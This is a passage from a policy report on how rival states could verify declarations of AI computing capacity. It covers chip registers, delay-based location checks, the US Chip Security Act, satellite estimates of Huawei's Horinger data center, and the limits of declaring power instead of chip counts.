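Waiting would work even less well if the treaty's production limits took effect. When capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, about 85 percent of it comes from chips less than two years old. If chips last six years, none of these would retire for at least four years. If factories made only enough to replace retired capacity, chips from before the treaty would still provide about 85 percent of the total after four years. Scher and colleagues describe the life of an AI chip as "typically only a few years", which may be an underestimate.

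They propose to find existing chips mainly through mandatory reporting and several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors. Investigators would also look for unusual electricity use, interview technicians and inspect suspicious buildings. Governments could offer owners money or cheap electricity to move chips into registered sites. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere.

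Baker and colleagues say, more cautiously, that states could perhaps verify the owners and locations of many existing chips after the fact. Smuggled chips would probably be the hardest to register. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China would be more likely to list them if the United States first promised not to punish the buyers.

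## Continuous location checks and declarations of sites and power

Even the draft treaty's register, which states would renew every 90 days, goes out of date between updates. States could keep the count current by having their chips report their locations every day. They could also declare the sites of their data centers and the power each site can supply, since these seem to change more slowly than the chips.

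### How a chip proves where it is

GPS is a poor fit for AI chips. Satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and fake signals can fool a receiver. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends timing messages instead:

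1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip, different for every chip.
2. A "landmark", which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time.
4. The landmark measures how long the reply took and calculates the greatest distance the message could have covered.
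5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all their circles overlap.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometers = one-way time in milliseconds × 200

IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. Messages between the two cities take 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, and a circle of that radius around the city doesn't reach China. If the owner has secretly resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, messages take 24.24 milliseconds each way and the limit is 4,848 kilometers, a radius that includes both Tokyo and Shanghai. The check can't prove that the chip is in China, but the owner's failure to prove that it is in Japan is reason enough to investigate.

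A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. A message from Moscow to New York may travel 11,050 kilometers, although the cities are only 7,500 kilometers apart. A quick reply is much stronger evidence that a chip is nearby, though signals can travel faster through air or space than through fiber. To set a limit that no signal could exceed, officials would have to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The circle around Osaka would then grow to a radius of about 1,400 kilometers and include parts of China. IAPS expects that under this stricter rule, perhaps more than half of the chips with honestly declared locations would fail to prove where they are.

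IAPS estimates that these methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm and the number of nearby landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on a working system, reports locations accurate to within 100 kilometers over much of the area it covers. This is easily enough to tell the United States from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, in the region where American officials worry most about smuggling.

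*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. IAPS thinks other recent Nvidia and AMD chips could probably run such a check after a software update, since they already have security modules. There seems to be no public sign of a similar feature on Huawei's chips.

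### What a reply doesn't show

A reply shows that a particular chip is running somewhere within an area, but not who owns the chip, who is renting it or what it is doing. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply before and after its owner rents it to a Chinese company.

A chip that stops responding to location checks may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in another country, so operators would still have to report retirements and prove them. Chips also can't respond until someone has installed and connected them. If that takes three months, even daily checks will miss the chips delivered in the past three months.

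The biggest problem with using location checks for a declaration between rivals is that they give only a minimum count. If 1 million chips respond from China, China has at least 1 million. It couldn't easily exaggerate its stock, but it could understate it by leaving chips disconnected. American export officials have an easier task because they can start from a list of chips sold abroad and ask about each one that doesn't respond.

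A determined state could also interfere with the keys, the network or the landmarks. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the keys the main security issue. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, instead proposes identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware, a method that recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. IAPS expects imperfect checks to deter companies that fear punishment and to raise costs for everyone else. But the party with a reason to cheat on a compute declaration is a government, which has far more resources than a smuggler.

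Officials would therefore still need to inspect some chips directly, and those inspections can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set out non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it sign a message in front of the inspector.

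Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. This would work for chips in storage as well as running ones, and the sample sizes in the previous section would apply. However, a Chinese military laboratory seems unlikely to comply.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some kind of location check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. If the act becomes law, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably tell whether someone had diverted them to a forbidden destination.

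The act doesn't require timed messages. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the committee's text, Rehman (2026) counts about four permitted options, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose among them. Rehman objects that inspections on a predictable schedule would give owners time to move chips, and that the deadlines are too long.

In mid-November, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December. Even if the act passes, it will add little to a count of chips in the United States, because it covers only chips that go abroad.

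Supporters argue that reliable checks would let the United States export more chips, because officials could worry less about where they end up. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, by the American advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, adds that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, and that audits could cover sites with no internet connection. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

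Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said company representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for proving where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so the tool probably covers only 1 or 2 percent of them.

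The announcement came just before Jensen Huang testified in Congress. On 3 December, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

China doesn't appear to have said whether it would accept location checks as part of an agreement, but it has been suspicious of American ones. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. Beijing has since told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's tool would therefore miss most of the new chips in China even if Beijing allowed it, and counting them would require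 Huawei's cooperation.

### Daily checks, quarterly reports and annual reports

The table compares the three for a stock whose capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

| | Annual report | Quarterly report | Daily location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True stock exceeds the last figure, just before the next one, by | 150% | 26% | 0.3%, counting only chips that can answer |
| Main cost | Staff time | Staff time, about 330 hours a year per company in the 2024 American proposal | Up to $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks |
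| What the recipient learns | One total a year | The pace of growth | Roughly where each chip is and when it is running |
| Role of the chipmaker | Sales records help with checking | Sales records help with checking | Keys, software and perhaps the landmarks |

Based on Avellar and Grunewald's estimates, the landmark servers used for location checks would cost less than a dollar per chip per year when spread over 20 million chips, which is trivial next to the price of a chip. The estimates leave out investigations of chips that stop responding, which would probably cost much more than the servers.

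Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because daily replies would let a rival watch a build-up almost as it happened and notice when a large group of chips went offline. Locating chips only to within 100 kilometers helps, since that may not identify the building. Governments would still be unlikely to connect military chips to a server that a rival could read, so they would have to report those chips some other way.

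Daily checks would also make each government depend on the other's companies. Nvidia would vouch for many of the chips in the United States, and Huawei for a growing share of those in China. Washington would have to trust Huawei to issue a key for every chip it makes and none for chips that don't exist, and Beijing would have to trust Nvidia to do the same. A neutral body could run the landmarks, but the keys come from the manufacturing process, so someone would have to monitor that too.

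Most of the gain in accuracy is possible without daily data. At the same growth rate, a weekly report would be at most 1.8 percent too low.

### What outsiders can infer about Horinger

A data center takes about two years to build, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. In November 2026, Epoch AI used this equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the method.

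The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers. Four finished buildings in the other zones have dense cooling. Epoch AI calculated from the type, size and number of their cooling units that these four could support 286 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that the servers themselves can use. About 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, which lowers the estimate to 216 megawatts.

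The analysts then looked for signs of activity. One image showed water vapor over a cooling tower, and another showed colored traces left by moving fan blades. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, with a combined 170 megawatts.

Epoch AI inferred the chip models at Horinger from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. It estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate would be a poor substitute for an honest declaration, but it is good enough for some comparisons. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate and eight times that of the top of the range.

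Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a timeline of the site.

| Date | AI buildings running | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projection) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

The power of a single site can change quickly. A declaration from March 2026 would have given one site's power as 42 megawatts, a quarter of the true figure by August. But the building that opened in August was visible as a shell 18 months earlier, in February 2025. If states declared sites under construction as well as working ones, with the planned power and opening date of each, the other side would know about most large increases long before they happened.

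One site also holds only a small part of a country's stock. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is about 3 percent of the total that China's ministry reported for September. Analysts would have to repeat the work at dozens of sites, and the smaller ones would be harder to recognize.

### More computing from the same megawatts

Declared power can stay constant while computing capacity rises, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Suppose a state declares a data center with 100 megawatts of IT power and its operator fills it with one model of Nvidia chip. In this example, which is original to this report, the power per chip includes a share of the server's power and is rounded from the ratings of Nvidia's standard systems.

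| Chip | Kilowatts per chip | Chips in 100 megawatts | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.8 | 125,000 | 40,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.3 | 77,000 | 77,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.9 | 53,000 | 133,000 |

If the operator replaces all its H100s with B300s, capacity rises by 73 percent, although the building has 31 percent fewer chips and the declared power is still 100 megawatts. Satellite images might show new cooling equipment or no change. A state that declared power would therefore need to declare its mix of chips too. Otherwise the recipient would know only that the site's capacity was between 40,000 and 133,000 H100e.

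From the A100 to the B300, capacity per megawatt grew by about 27 percent a year. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, power must roughly double each year, so most of the growth comes from additional power. Actual power would exceed a declared national total in megawatts by 25 percent after about 3.9 months, compared with 2.9 months for capacity declared in H100e. A declaration of power therefore stays accurate slightly longer, but it would still need quarterly updates.

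Comparing countries by megawatts is also misleading. At Horinger's ratio, 100 megawatts of Huawei chips provide about 48,000 H100e, a little over a third as much as the B300s. If the United States and China each declared 1,000 megawatts, they would appear to have equal computing capacity when they didn't. The ratio doesn't always improve with newer chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to use Huawei's Ascend 950 and to add only about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 in the buildings now running. The newer chip may have advantages that don't show up in a count of 8-bit operations.

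### What a rival could check alone

| Declared item | What a rival could establish without the host's help |
|---|---|
| Sites of large data centers | Most of them, from satellite images and public records |
| Large sites under construction | Most of them, often more than a year before they open |
| Power capacity of a site | A rough figure, from its cooling equipment |
| Number and models of chips | A wide range, if sales figures are available |
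| Locations of individual chips | Nothing, unless the chips answer |
| Who uses the chips | Little, apart from what companies publish and spies find out |

Public records were important at Horinger. Epoch AI learned from a local government notice when the fourth building was complete, and company documents helped it identify the servers. China could stop publishing such records if it thought they helped its rivals, but a declaration could oblige both sides to keep them available.

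A list of sites would be weakest against deliberate concealment. Chips come from a small number of factories, and Scher and Thiergart expect tracking them to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. They add that advances in training methods will let many separate data centers work as one, so a state wouldn't need a single large building that satellites could find.

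Customs records offer another check that doesn't need the host's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. No satellite photographed those servers, and even if their chips could have answered timed messages, the new owners would have had good reason to keep them offline.
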